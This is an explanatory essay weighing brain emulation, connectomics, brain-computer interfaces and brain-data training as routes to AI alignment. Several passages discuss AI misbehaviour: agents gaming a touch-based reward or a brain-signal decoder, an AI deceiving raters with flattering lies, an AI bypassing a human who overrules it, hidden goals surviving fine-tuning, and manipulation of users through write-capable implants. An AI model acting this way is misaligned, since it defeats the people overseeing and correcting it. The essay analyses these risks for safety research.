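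An organoid has no behaviour, though, so nobody can check whether its emulation behaves correctly. Thiergart also worried that a piece of tissue might lack control signals from elsewhere in the brain. A whole animal avoids both problems. Recording and then scanning a zebrafish larva, as Harvard, Janelia and Google Research did, is in effect the same test on an animal that can swim, and it may prove more useful.

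Sandberg proposed a test, the "neural pretty-printer", that needs no brain tissue. A program takes an artificial network whose function is known, rewrites it as realistic neurons, folds them into a three-dimensional block, and produces fake scans of the block. Researchers then try to recover the original function from the scans. The workshop group behind the idea estimated that it would take six months and cost $750,000. The test would catch software errors cheaply, but it can't reveal a biological process that its designers left out.

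Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied to the dialogue the next day with *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*. He doubts that anyone will upload a brain without first understanding how it works. In a comment on Byrnes's post, a member of another workshop group agreed that modelling all the low-level detail looked enormously complex and expensive. That group wanted to avoid such modelling by recording a mouse's whole life on video, training an artificial network to behave like the mouse, and checking the match against a scan of the mouse's connectome. They estimated the cost at about $10 million. By the strict definition, this would begin as a simulation, and how much of an emulation it became would depend on how tightly the scan constrained it.

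### An upload that cannot learn

Dalrymple acknowledged a larger gap in his plan in a comment under the dialogue, where he wrote that uploads made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. According to jacobjacob, Dalrymple had earlier likened such an upload to H.M., a patient who could not form new memories.

How much this matters depends on the job. One commenter guessed that a frozen copy of a gold medallist, scanned on the way into the International Mathematical Olympiad, would still do well, though AI models have since reached gold-medal standard themselves. Another commenter replied that the medallist did most of the real figuring out over months of practice beforehand. A frozen copy of the physicist Edward Witten would know a great deal of string theory, but it could not spend weeks building new ideas on top of one another, as Witten does. Frozen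 researchers could still be useful if hard problems can be split into short tasks for workers who remember nothing of the other tasks, an idea called factored cognition. Dalrymple is very unsure whether problems can be split this way.

Giving an upload the ability to learn requires the brain's learning rules. djbinder treats these as the critical uncertainty in the whole enterprise, and expects a frozen emulation to behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but not longer. Written as an equation, a learning rule R would look like this:

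S(t + T) = R(k, S(t), I, T).

Here k is the type of neuron, S(t) is its molecular state at the start, I is the input it receives, and T is the time that passes. To find R, a researcher would ideally examine a neuron, stimulate it for an hour, and examine it again. But the only methods that show the state in enough detail kill the cell, so no neuron can be scanned twice. Researchers could instead grow many similar neurons, treat them alike, and scan them at different times. Nobody knows how well the results would apply to neurons in a working brain.

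Approximate learning rules may not be good enough. Antidepressants change how people process emotion, and sedatives such as Valium make it harder to form memories. Djbinder adds that a difference of one amino acid in the enzyme COMT measurably affects how people think. By contrast, patients who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak. These findings suggest that an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules would be coherent and recognisable, but that its personality would drift from the original's, as if it were permanently on a drug.

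The comparison is partly reassuring, because millions of people take antidepressants and remain trustworthy. But doctors tested those drugs on people before they reached the market, and nobody would have tested the effects of a modelling error. Such an error could even push the emulation into a state that no living brain can enter. Anyone hoping to rely on a particular researcher's judgement would want to know that the emulation still had it after a year.

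### What the learning rules might cost

For each measurement, technicians would grow neurons from stem cells for one to three months, stimulate them, preserve them, stain them, and examine them under a microscope for 15 to 60 minutes. djbinder, who made these rough estimates with help from the AI model Claude, puts the running cost at $30 to $100 per measurement.

| Measurements | Microscopes | Cost of a one-year campaign |
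|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 1 | About $5 million |
| 1 million | 60 | About $100 million |
| 10 million | 600 | $500 million to $1 billion |
| 100 million | 6,000 | $5 billion to $10 billion |

Nobody knows which row is right. Researchers worked out the classic timing rule for one type of synapse from about a hundred recordings, and models of single signalling pathways took 1,000 to 10,000 measurements. A human brain has somewhere between 100 and 1,000 types of neuron. If each type could be studied separately, a million measurements might be enough. But if the rules depend on which types are connected, 300 types would give about 45,000 possible pairs, and 2,000 measurements for each pair would come to 90 million.

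Most of this work might need to be done only once, since people differ much more in their wiring than in their learning rules. But the rules do vary, as the COMT example shows, so copying a particular person might require further experiments on neurons with that person's genes.

The alternative is to calculate the rules by simulating the molecules in a small part of a neuron. A simulation can record every moment without killing anything, which might make each run worth 10 to 100 physical measurements, but it currently costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much. One recent simulation of ten seconds of activity at the receiving end of a single synapse took about 2,400 processor-hours, while memories take minutes or hours to form.

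Researchers have made less progress on this obstacle since 2023 than on any of the others. According to djbinder, nobody has tried to find the full rules for even one type of neuron, and the most advanced simulation of a whole worm still cannot learn.

### What AI will speed up first and last

One participant in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* ranked the work by how soon AI would accelerate it:

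1. Turning images into a wiring map, which AI had been speeding up since about 2017.
2. Working out a brain's activity from its map.
3. Steering microscopes so that they spend their time where they will learn most.
4. Designing the microscopes and the machines that slice and prepare tissue.
5. Planning the mass production of the microscopes, and repairing and replacing them when they fail.

The first of these has gone much as predicted, since Google's PATHFINDER has greatly reduced the human labour of proofreading. The next two are mainly software problems, an area where METR has measured rapid progress. The participant thought automating the last would take something close to a superintelligence able to maintain a fleet of robots. Others added that running physical experiments and noticing what the model has left out would also be slow.

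Physical work limits how much AI can speed up a project. If physical work takes up a fraction f of the project's time and AI makes everything else instantaneous, the project goes at most 1/f times as fast. If that fraction is a quarter, a 15-year programme would still take nearly four years. Spending more on microscopes can shorten the physical work, but neurons still take more than a week to mature, and each round of experiments has to wait for the previous round's results.

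At the end of the dialogue, jacobjacob asked Dalrymple what he would do in his first week with $1 billion. Dalrymple said he would start separate teams on serial and parallel barcoding, build a beamline dedicated to brain imaging, manufacture organoids containing many types of human neuron, and buy a few microscopes to study them. He would also recruit a team to predict neural activity from protein maps, design robotic assembly lines for microscopes, and finish the work on the worm. None of these projects was aimed at the brain's learning rules. He also thinks that even an upload that could learn would not save the world, which is part of the reason he no longer works on uploading.

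## Mapping the brain circuits behind human motives

Dalrymple's plan would have done little good until it reached a whole human brain. Steven Byrnes, who doubts that anyone will upload a brain without understanding it, thinks a map of the right parts could help much sooner. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), he argues that better brain mapping would help researchers find the circuits behind human motives. AI developers may one day have to design motives for a machine, and knowing how human motives work would help them. This is the most developed argument that research towards emulation could be useful before any emulation exists.

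### The learning system and the steering system

In Byrnes's account, most of the brain is a learning system, made up of the cortex, thalamus, striatum and cerebellum, which learns skills and beliefs from experience. A much smaller steering system, in the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies innate drives such as hunger, fear and the wish for company, and marks some outcomes as good and others as bad. For example, a baby finds burns painful without being taught, but has to learn that stoves cause them.

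Engineers make the same division in reinforcement learning. A reward function computes a score r at each moment from what is happening, and a learning algorithm looks for the behaviour that makes the expected total,

V = E[r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …],

as large as possible. The same algorithm can learn to win at chess or to lose at it, depending on which result earns the reward.

AGI needs a powerful learning algorithm, such as the one the cortex runs, but making AGI kind also requires a suitable reward function, and the human steering system is the best example available. Byrnes would therefore like neuroscientists to work out the steering system first and the cortex much later. If the cortex came first, people would have algorithms capable of AGI but wouldn't know how to make them compassionate, even if they wanted to.

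Byrnes thinks neuroscientists are studying the brain in the wrong order. Nearly all the best researchers with a talent for algorithms study the learning system. They ask how a reward signal changes what the brain has learned, while Byrnes wants to know how the brain computes that signal. The cortex has a fairly uniform design, so it is also probably easier to understand than the steering system, which he estimates contains a few thousand small groups of neurons, each with its own job. Together, a handful of laboratories carefully describe about ten of these groups a year, and at that pace 2,000 groups would take two centuries.

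AI companies have little reason to do this research, because they can build AGI without knowing how compassion works. Byrnes sees this as a reason to fund the research deliberately.

### What a wiring map would add

Anatomists already trace connections in the hypothalamus, typically by injecting a substance that travels along nerve fibres and seeing where it ends up. Byrnes has read hundreds of these studies and says he would trade twenty papers based on functional MRI, which measures blood flow, for one tracing study. But each study covers only a few connections. Scientists know the hunger circuits well because obesity is a major disease, but they have neglected many other circuits.

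A connectome would show the connections of every group of neurons at once. A researcher could start from neurons with a known role in social behaviour, list everything that connects to them, and look for groups placed to combine information about other animals with reward signals. Experiments would then test those groups first. Byrnes expects a map of the cortex to be much less revealing, because it would mostly record what one animal had learned rather than how it learned. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who wrote the forum post calling emulation research net harmful, is less sure that such maps are safe.

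A map can't show when a group of neurons fires or what happens to the animal when it does. It may also miss neuropeptides, which the hypothalamus uses heavily and which the fly modellers had to leave out. Byrnes hopes future maps will record neuropeptides and their receptors as well as the wiring, and E11 Bio has told him that its methods should allow this. Even then, the data wouldn't identify which circuits produce compassion. Researchers would need a theory of what such a circuit should look like, and then experiments on living animals to test it.

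### A circuit for loneliness in mice

Research on loneliness is one example of those experiments. *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis* (2025) starts from the observation that mice kept alone become unusually sociable when they get company again, much as a hungry animal eats more when food returns. The experimenters compared several strains of mouse, chose one highly sensitive to isolation and one moderately sensitive, and looked for neurons that became active during isolation or reunion.

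They found two groups of neurons in the preoptic nucleus, a small part of the hypothalamus. According to the 2023 preprint of the same study, one group is active while a mouse is alone. Activating these "isolation" neurons makes the mouse seek company and appears to be unpleasant for it. Silencing them reduces the burst of sociability after a period alone. The other group becomes active when the mouse is reunited with others. Activating these "reunion" neurons makes the mouse less interested in company and appears to be pleasant.

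The reunion neurons respond to gentle touch and directly inhibit the isolation neurons. This suggests that loneliness in mice works rather like a thermostat. Lack of contact switches on an unpleasant signal, the mouse looks for company, and touch switches the signal off. Mice seem to need touch to satisfy their social need.

A connectome with labelled cell types could have shown the inhibitory link between the two groups and where the isolation neurons send their signals. But the experimenters needed living animals to learn that one group is active in lonely mice and that touch quiets it.

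The circuit is also only part of the explanation. *Dorsal Raphe Dopamine Neurons Represent the Experience of Social Isolation* (2016), an earlier mouse study, links a similar state to dopamine neurons in the brainstem. In isolated mice, these neurons responded more strongly to the first contact with another mouse, and activating them with light increased the animals' preference for company. A short period of isolation also changed the synapses leading to these neurons, so a map of a mouse's brain might depend partly on whether the mouse had company in its last days.

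### From a circuit to a reward function

Suppose an engineer wanted to give an AI agent this drive. Let n be its need for company, from 0 to 1. A simple version would be

dn/dt = a(1 − n) while alone, dn/dt = −bn during contact, and r = −cn.

Here a sets how fast loneliness builds up, b how fast contact relieves it, and c how bad it is. An agent trained on this reward would look for company after time alone and stop once its loneliness was relieved. If it instead received a fixed reward for every minute of contact, it would stay in company indefinitely. The values of a and b would have to come from measurements of behaviour, since synapse counts don't give them.

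The drive's obvious weakness is that the mouse's circuit detects touch rather than friendship. A clever agent might satisfy the drive just as well with a soft brush, or by altering its own touch sensor. Wanting company is also different from caring what happens to the companion, so an AI with a perfect copy of this drive could be sociable and still ruthless.

Compassion is probably much harder to copy. To be moved by a friend's bad news, a person has to understand it, which takes concepts the learning system acquired over years. The steering system somehow has to respond to those concepts, although evolution could not have fixed in advance where each brain would store them. A map may be most useful for helping to explain how the steering system does this.

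The Future of Life Institute's 2025 interview *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)* covers two approaches to making AGI safe. Designers could keep it under control ("controlled AGI") or give it something like human social drives ("social-instinct AGI"). Byrnes's argument for the second approach is that people can be kind, so a sufficiently humanlike AGI could be too. But human drives also produce spite and a desire for status, which engineers would want to leave out, and nobody knows whether compassion would still work without them.

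### The $150 million proposal

In August 2025 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, published *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, a plan to produce such maps. Adam Marblestone, who co-founded the nonprofit Convergent Research, and Andrew Payne, who runs E11 Bio, wrote it. *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* asks Congress to give the National Science Foundation an extra $30 million a year for five years. About $50 million of the total would buy microscopes, robots and data storage, and $100 million would pay for staff, supplies and computing.

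The money would fund a nonprofit that would employ a team of engineers and biologists full-time and close when the maps were finished. Marblestone and Payne think that university laboratories can't put dozens of engineers on one project for that long, and that companies won't pay for maps that everyone can use for free. The project would map a male and a female mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. Marblestone and Payne chose these animals for their contrasting social lives. Prairie voles form monogamous pairs, tree shrews are highly territorial, and naked mole-rats live in cooperative colonies.

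| Year | Planned result |
|---|---|
| 1 | Microscopes installed; a pilot map of 10 cubic millimetres |
| 2 | Complete male mouse connectome, with cell types and main neurotransmitters |
| 3 | Reward circuits labelled; an online viewer for AI laboratories |
| 4 | Three more species; a public event where alignment researchers search for steering circuits |
| 5 | Final data released; facility opened to outside users |

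This timetable is very ambitious, because a whole mouse brain is about fifty times as large as the first year's pilot map. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience* says the federal programme already working towards a mouse connectome will take many years. The budget comes to $30 million a brain, which leaves little to spare if the first mouse costs $100 million or more, as Schons expects.

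With only one vole and two mice to compare, researchers could not easily tell species differences from individual ones. This problem matters less in the steering system than in the cortex, because innate circuits should vary less from one animal to the next. Still, a vole's brain will differ from a mouse's in many ways, and only experiments can show which differences make the vole monogamous.

Some of the plan is also in tension with Byrnes's reasons for wanting the maps. He hopes people can learn about drives from them without learning how to build AGI. But the proposal ends with a workshop to plan "brain-inspired neuromorphic spin-offs" and lists training students in brain-inspired AI engineering as a benefit.

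### The White House citation

The idea reached the federal government within a year. *Science*, a White House report on research policy from July 2026, suggests that an "X-Lab" could map reward and motivation circuits in several small mammals. X-Labs are independent research teams that the NSF funds under a new programme. According to the report, the maps would help medicine with depression, addiction and autism, and give AI developers "a biological reference architecture for building more robust systems". An endnote to this passage cites the essay by Marblestone and Payne.

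The report calls this X-Lab hypothetical, and the passage commits no money to it. The accompanying memo on budget priorities for 2028, *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (Kratsios and Vought, 2026), recommends X-Labs as a model and lists neuroscience among the subjects worth funding. But it sets no target for brain mapping, and one of its main aims is to shift spending towards physics, engineering and computer science.

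The White House report says that the brain's natural circuits keep impulses in check and align short-term behaviour with long-term goals. They don't do this very reliably, as the report's mention of addiction suggests. Evolution gave people a liking for sugar because it once helped them survive, and they now eat enough of it to make themselves ill. Alignment researchers fear an AI that would pursue its reward in the same way.

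In The Transmitter's *Neuroscientists weigh in on White House proposal for ‘moonshot infrastructure’ for connectomics*, Jason Shepherd, a neurobiologist at the University of Utah, welcomed large programmes but feared that they would displace curiosity-driven research, which has already lost federal funding. Jeff Lichtman, a Harvard pioneer of connectomics, pointed out that the field began in universities and would not exist if everyone in it had wanted to get rich. These worries matter for Byrnes's plan because he expects small laboratories to work out what the mapped circuits do, and fewer people would be left to do that work if Congress paid for the map by cutting their grants.

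### Whether a mouse can tell us about human values

Mice and people both have a hypothalamus, and drives such as hunger and thirst probably work similarly in both, but it is less certain that social drives do. Byrnes seriously doubts that even a chimpanzee's social drives are close enough to a human's, so he would prefer human data. Studying the five proposed animals might show how a mammalian brain builds a social drive, which would make the human version easier to recognise, but it couldn't explain why a person gives money to strangers on another continent. Naked mole-rats, the proposal's model of cooperation, are known for attacking members of other colonies.

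Mapping a human hypothalamus may be a compromise between mapping five small animals' brains and mapping a whole human brain. The hypothalamus has a volume of about four cubic centimetres, or roughly eight mouse brains, so mapping it would be far cheaper than mapping the whole brain. It would be a reasonable next step if the mouse project worked. The brainstem is several times larger but still manageable by comparison. However, every fibre arriving from the cortex would stop at the edge of the map, and those fibres probably matter a great deal for compassion.

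### Whether it would apply to language models

Once a language model has learned to predict text, developers adjust its behaviour with rewards, often based on people's ratings of its answers. Marblestone and Payne think this changes how a model behaves but may leave hidden goals untouched, just as a sociopath can learn good manners without caring about others. They want to use the brain's reward circuits as a template for a better approach.

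It's hard to see how a developer would use the mouse circuit for this. A language model has no skin, and it learns about friendship from an enormous number of descriptions. The general arrangement of mammalian drives might transfer, though. Mammals have several drives that compete, and some stop when the animal has had enough. An AI whose rewards worked this way might be less likely to pursue one goal regardless of the consequences, but developers can already test that idea without mapping any brains.

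Byrnes's research is meant for AI that is more brain-like than language models and driven mainly by reward. In 2023 he expected language models to stop improving before they could transform the world, and he thought a system of this kind would probably overtake them. METR's measurements show little sign of that plateau so far. If language models become AGI, his research programme loses much of its purpose. It could still matter if they then invent a brain-like successor, because someone would have to choose its goals.

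### The argument for starting early

If Congress funded the IFP project in the 2028 budget, work could begin in October 2027. If the project stayed on schedule, the first mouse map would be ready in autumn 2029 and the last of the five in 2032. Both dates are well before Erdil's forecast of 2040 but after the AI Futures Project's forecast of 2027.

Human data would take much longer. In 2023 Byrnes thought it reasonable to hope for a human connectome in the 2030s if everything went well. He thought that, with enough effort and luck, a radical advance in mapping might even let emulation arrive a year or two before other forms of AGI. He now speaks of a bare-bones human connectome in about 2040, or 2050 or later if money is short or the technology proves difficult. Researchers would then need years to make sense of it.

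Byrnes replies that these delays are the reason to begin now. Researchers must develop the methods, make the map, form a theory about a circuit, and test it in animals, in that order, and they may then have to go back for a better map. A funder who waits until AGI is obviously close can't make up the lost years. He also thinks the data would be valuable to whoever works on alignment later, even if they are much more capable than today's researchers. Although he thinks AGI will probably arrive within twenty years, he sees a substantial chance that it won't.

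This is a good argument for starting early if the research is worth doing. Its value depends on how likely AGI is to arrive late and how much a map would help. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AGI arrives late enough for the results to be used, and that they would then raise the chance of solving alignment by one percentage point. The project would raise the overall chance by 0.2 percentage points, which would be a very good return on $150 million. But the one-point figure is a guess, and it may be far too high for maps that don't include a human brain. The mouse experiments can also proceed without a complete connectome, as the loneliness study did, so a funder unsure about the maps could start by paying for more of these experiments.

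## Brain-computer interfaces as an early benefit

Nobody has yet made the maps that Byrnes wants, but people already use brain-computer interfaces, which a commenter on GMcGowan's 2022 post suggested as an early benefit. Some developers of these devices also see them as a way to cope with AI. Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink, said in 2019 that people would "have the option of merging with AI", according to R&D World. OpenAI has invested in another interface company, Merge Labs, and says in *Investing in Merge Labs* that it wants anyone to be able to "seamlessly interact with AI". So far, the devices mostly help paralysed people speak and use computers.

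### How the devices reach neurons

When a neuron spikes, the voltage in the fluid around it changes briefly, and a nearby metal electrode can detect the change. Vance describes in *The Merge* how Neuralink implants its electrodes. A surgeon removes a circle of skull, and a robot sews fine threads into the motor cortex, the area that controls movement. Software then learns which patterns of spikes go with which attempted movements. A speech implant works the same way, but with movements of the lips, tongue and larynx. The software identifies the sounds the person is trying to make and works out the most likely words. Electrodes can also stimulate the brain, because a small current makes nearby neurons fire.

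The company Synchron makes an implant, the Stentrode, that doesn't require opening the skull. It is a mesh tube, with 16 electrodes in its first version, that a doctor guides up through the jugular vein until it sits in a blood vessel against the motor cortex. From there, the electrodes pick up the combined activity of many neurons rather than individual spikes. Ten volunteers have used the first version to send messages and shop online. Infobae's *Synchron, rival de Neuralink, frenó las pruebas de su implante cerebral* (November 2026) reported that Synchron had paused trials of the second version because of a fault in the cable that carries the signals.

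Ultrasound devices need no electrodes. Active neurons draw extra blood, and echoes from the moving blood show where the neurons are active, though the blood flow changes a second or more after they fire. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023*, a write-up of a meeting of 16 researchers, puts the resolution at about 100 micrometres, so each point in the image covers many cells. Merge Labs hopes to get more detail by adding proteins that strengthen the neurons' signals, but Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* says the work is at a very early stage. Focused ultrasound can also make neurons more or less active.

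### What they can do now

The best evidence comes from *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026), which followed a man paralysed by the nerve disease ALS. Over nearly two years, he used a speech implant at home for more than 3,800 hours, produced almost two million words and kept a full-time job. When he repeated sentences from a screen, the software got more than 99% of words right. In everyday use, he rated 53% of sentences as completely correct at the first attempt.

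Neuralink has more participants but has published less about them. The US regulator has approved Neuralink's first pivotal trial, the large study required before a device can be sold (Silverman, *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*). The company's fastest speech result comes from one person's first week of use (El Español, *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma*, 2026), with a reported error rate of 5.8% (*Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли*, 2026). A third company, Paradromics, has begun a speech trial (News India Times, *She lost her voice*).

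| Device | Electrodes | Fastest speech in words a minute | People so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implant studied by Card and colleagues | 256 | 56 (average in daily use) | 1 |
| Neuralink | 1,024 | 75 (one person) | More than 30, for all uses |
| Paradromics Connexus | More than 400 | No figure given | 1, with up to 10 planned |
| Synchron Stentrode, first version | 16 | Does not decode speech | 10 |

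People type about 36 words a minute on a phone and speak about 160 in conversation, according to *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*. Implanted interfaces greatly help people who can't speak, but using one would be slower than talking for anyone else.

Adding electrodes helps less and less. A study of 20 older implants, which Infobae's *Implantes cerebrales en personas con parálisis siguieron captando señales* (2026) summarises, found that some still worked after seven years, and that the quality of decoding Q rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of electrodes n:

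Q ≈ a + b log n.

Going from 100 electrodes to 1,000 would therefore help about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. But the participants were only moving a cursor, so the rule may not hold for a device that covers many parts of the brain.

### Reading approval from the brain

The human ratings that developers use to train language models contain very little information. A choice between two answers gives at most one bit, and a score out of ten gives at most log₂ 10, about 3.3 bits. A brain recording might show amusement, disgust, doubt and a dozen other reactions at once. Fifteen reactions, each on a ten-point scale, would come to about 50 bits. If a person judged one answer every ten seconds, the brain-computer interface would have to carry five bits a second.

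Current implants can nearly reach that rate. The man in the study by Card and colleagues controlled a cursor at 2.9 bits a second, and Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) reports the company's claim that several participants have matched the 8 to 10 bits a second of an able-bodied person with a mouse. But these implants record commands to muscles. Emotional reactions depend partly on much deeper regions, such as the insula and amygdala, and researchers would have to learn what each signal means by asking people how they feel. A rater without an implant could also score the fifteen reactions one by one, which would be slower but far cheaper. The interface is therefore worth having only if it picks up something that the rater can't or won't report.

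At the 2023 workshop, participants imagined much of humanity wearing interfaces, so that an AI could test people's reactions to an action before taking it. Healthy people would have to be willing to use the device. Paradromics expects its implant to cost $150,000 to $250,000, so equipping 1,000 raters would cost at least $150 million, excluding surgery. Infobae cites a safety report of six serious adverse events linked to the device or the surgery among 14 earlier volunteers. None caused permanent major disability. A person who has lost their voice might gladly accept the risk, but it's hard to justify for rating a chatbot's answers. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, adds that the groups studied are small and the long-term follow-up is incomplete.

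An AI could also learn to game the signal. Training rewards whatever scores well, including answers that the decoder overrates. If the decoder badly overrates one answer in a thousand, a system that tries 10,000 answers will find about ten of these. Even an accurate decoder could be exploited, because the AI chooses what the rater sees, and a flattering lie can produce sincere approval. Brain signals are harder for a rater to fake than a typed score, and they could reveal unease the rater is too polite to mention, but they don't solve the problem of a rater who has been deceived. It would be safer to keep the brain signal out of training and use it only to check the finished system.

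*Brain computer interfaces and brain organoids in AI* disputes the idea that alignment is hard because AI would struggle to understand human values. Language models already know a great deal about what people want, and the harder problem is getting a system to act on that knowledge. The extra information from brain-computer interfaces might also help with this by improving the reward, but only if the system can't find an easier way to earn it.

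### Overseeing a fleet of agents

Faster oversight requires information to flow both ways. The AI's work has to reach a person, and the person's verdict has to get back. To see the scale of the problem, imagine a company running 1,000 AI agents that each write 40 words a second. Together they write

1,000 × 40 × 60 = 2.4 million words a minute.

The fleet would write 43,000 words for every word Card's participant could give it through his implant. In 49 seconds, it would write as many words as he said through the implant in nearly two years.

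A faster implant would narrow the gap but not close it. In *Think Fast*, Paradromics reports more than 200 bits a second in preclinical tests. At roughly ten bits a word, that would be 1,200 words a minute, and the agents would still write 2,000 times as much. That rate is also the hardware's capacity, and a person may think of things to say much more slowly.

The overseer's own reading and thinking speed is a tighter limit. An adult reads about 240 words a minute, a ten-thousandth of the fleet's output, and speech implants don't speed up reading. Suppose a reviewer spends a minute studying each piece of work and five seconds entering a verdict. A perfect interface would save only the five seconds, allowing about 8% more verdicts. The company could instead have other AI systems summarise the work and ask a person only about the important decisions. The person would then need to enter so few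 words that a keyboard would be fast enough.

Musk disagrees about the limit. In October 2026 he predicted that output through Neuralink would vastly exceed the fastest speech or typing within a few years. There is some evidence that muscles slow people down. Card's participant sped up from about 30 words a minute to more than 50 when he stopped trying to make sound and only mouthed the words, and Paradromics' first speech participant has produced a sentence by imagining it. But both still formed sentences a word at a time. To go much faster than speech, a device would have to pick up ideas before they became words, and none of these trials has done that.

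In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, the fullest survey of the arguments, niplav objects that interfaces offer only a constant speed-up. If they make overseers twice as effective, the advantage disappears once the AI is twice as capable. METR's measure of AI progress is doubling every few months, which suggests that a twofold gain might not last long, though a doubling on that measure isn't the same as a doubling in the difficulty of oversight.

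### Enhanced thinking and merging with AI

Some supporters want interfaces to make people smarter so that people can solve alignment themselves. The suggestions niplav collects include looking up facts by thought, holding eleven things in mind instead of seven, and sending a complicated idea directly to a colleague. All of these require a device that can write information to the brain as well as read from it.

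To help with looking up facts, the device would have to deliver information faster than reading, which already takes in about 40 bits a second at ten bits a word. Adding working memory would be harder, because the device would have to store whatever the cortex was holding and return it within a fraction of a second in a form the cortex could use. Nobody knows what that form is, so nobody can say what data rate the link would need. The speech implants in these trials only carry signals out of the brain.

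If enhancement worked, AI developers would want it as much as safety researchers would. Interfaces that helped both groups equally would bring dangerous AI sooner, along with the means to control it. Safety would gain an advantage only if a company with a long lead reserved its devices for people working on alignment, but Neuralink and Merge Labs both have ties to companies that build AI. AE Studio started out hoping to enhance people and planned to spend its consulting profits on interfaces, but in *The 'Neglected Approaches' Approach* (December 2023), Cameron Berg called this the firm's initial theory and set out an alignment agenda.

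Merging with AI goes further, and its supporters rarely explain what it would involve. niplav found no clear account and worked out some possibilities, such as having a human brain do an AI system's long-term planning. The interface would then have to convey every important plan and enough background for the person to judge it. If the AI could draft a plan in a second and the person took ten minutes to consider it, the pair would work about 600 times slower than the AI alone. Competitors would be tempted to leave the person out. An AI with bad goals would also have an incentive to bypass a person who kept overruling it. Merging therefore seems to require an AI that already accepts human interference, which is much of what alignment is meant to achieve.

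A link that writes to the brain also gives the AI a way to influence the user. People have long practice at resisting what others tell them, but brains didn't evolve to resist interference with their neurons. niplav accepts that using devices that only read from the brain prevents direct takeover, though the AI could still learn about human psychology faster. If the user is looking at a screen, the AI could also see which words affected them and adjust the next ones. In one prototype, a Neuralink participant can already give spoken-style commands by thought to Grok, an AI from another of Musk's companies, and Grok then operates the computer. A read-only rule is sensible for devices like this, but it rules out enhancement and most forms of merging.

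### Would emulation research produce better interfaces?

Researchers in both fields want to record living neurons on a large scale. They could share better electrodes, ultrasound, proteins that make neurons easier to detect, safe ways to deliver the genes for those proteins to the brain, and software that models neural activity. But most emulation plans also depend on mapping a dead brain, which doesn't help decode speech. Interface companies spend heavily on surgical robots, wireless electronics and clinical trials, which are of little use for emulation.

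Their recordings are also far too sparse for emulation. At one neuron per electrode, Neuralink's implant would record about one in 84 million of a human brain's neurons. Adding electrodes damages tissue, and neurotechnologists call the ratio of damaged cells to recorded ones the "butcher number". Even with a butcher number of one, recording 1% of a human brain's neurons would damage another 860 million. A commenter on the workshop write-up concedes that electrodes don't scale but calls them just the first generation. If ultrasound or some other method scales, emulation researchers will benefit from it, so interfaces may help emulation more than emulation helps interfaces.

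The same comment defends interfaces on the grounds that they draw on mostly separate funding and expertise. That should reassure alignment funders who worry that interfaces are taking their money, but it is also a good reason not to count interfaces among the benefits of emulation research. Neuralink raised $650 million in 2025 and Synchron raised $200 million that autumn, while emulation remains a tiny field. Funding emulation laboratories would be a very indirect way to get better implants.

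GMcGowan's advice to pursue interfaces directly is therefore sound, with one exception. Anyone who wants to read approval from the brain needs to know which circuits produce it, and maps of the kind Byrnes wants could show surgeons where to put the electrodes. Before paying for such a map, a funder could test whether the signal is useful. Researchers could use existing scalp sensors to record volunteers' brain activity as they rate an AI's answers, then check whether the recordings predict mistakes that the ratings miss. This would need no surgery, and if the recordings added nothing, the funder could avoid paying for the map.

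## AI systems trained on human brain data and behaviour

A developer who can't copy a brain could still use recordings of brains to train an AI system. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of how this might make AI safer. It takes people as a model because they usually cope with unfamiliar situations and can cooperate. But people also wage wars and favour their own kind, so the paper proposes copying only selected human qualities. This avoids the question of whose brain to copy, but it requires knowing how the brain produces those qualities, which nobody does yet.

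Their roadmap covers eight proposals. One is detailed simulation from connectomes, which is emulation itself, and another is to work out the brain's own reward functions, as Byrnes wants to do. Others would borrow neuroscientists' methods for looking inside AI systems, build better models of human reasoning, or train AI agents on tasks in roughly the order in which evolution posed them to animals. Three proposals use brain recordings as training data:

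- A sensory digital twin is a network that learns to predict how neurons in a sensory system, such as vision, respond to whatever the animal perceives.
- An embodied digital twin also learns from the animal's movements, and it controls a virtual body.
- Fine-tuning on brain data means adjusting an existing AI model until its internal activity resembles that of a person doing the same task.

Mineault and colleagues hope that fine-tuning would teach a model how people reach a decision as well as what they decide. A system that copies only the decisions may have found a shortcut that fails in new circumstances.

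### Vision networks that imitate the brain

These ideas are easiest to test in vision, because image classifiers have a weakness that people lack. An attacker can change a photograph of a chihuahua so slightly that nobody sees a difference, and a network will label it a microwave with high confidence. If networks make such mistakes because they represent images differently from brains, training them to represent images as brains do should make those mistakes less common.

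Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, tried this with mice. They showed the animals 5,100 greyscale pictures while recording about 8,000 neurons at a time in the visual cortex, and calculated how similar the brain's responses to each pair of pictures were. They then trained a network to classify images while keeping a penalty low:

L = L(task) + α × L(similarity).

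L(task) measures the network's classification errors, L(similarity) measures how much the network and the mouse brain differ in which images they represent as similar, and α sets the weight of L(similarity). The brain-trained network classified about 50% of the noisiest images correctly, compared with about 20% for an ordinary network. The raw neural recordings were too erratic to produce this benefit, so Li and colleagues trained another network to predict the neurons' responses and used its cleaner predictions instead.

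*Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid, 2024) showed that the mouse data weren't necessary. The mouse-based similarities correlated strongly (0.83) with a simple comparison of the pictures' pixels. When a version of that comparison replaced the neural data, the network became just as robust. Both networks also failed against the same attack, SimBA.

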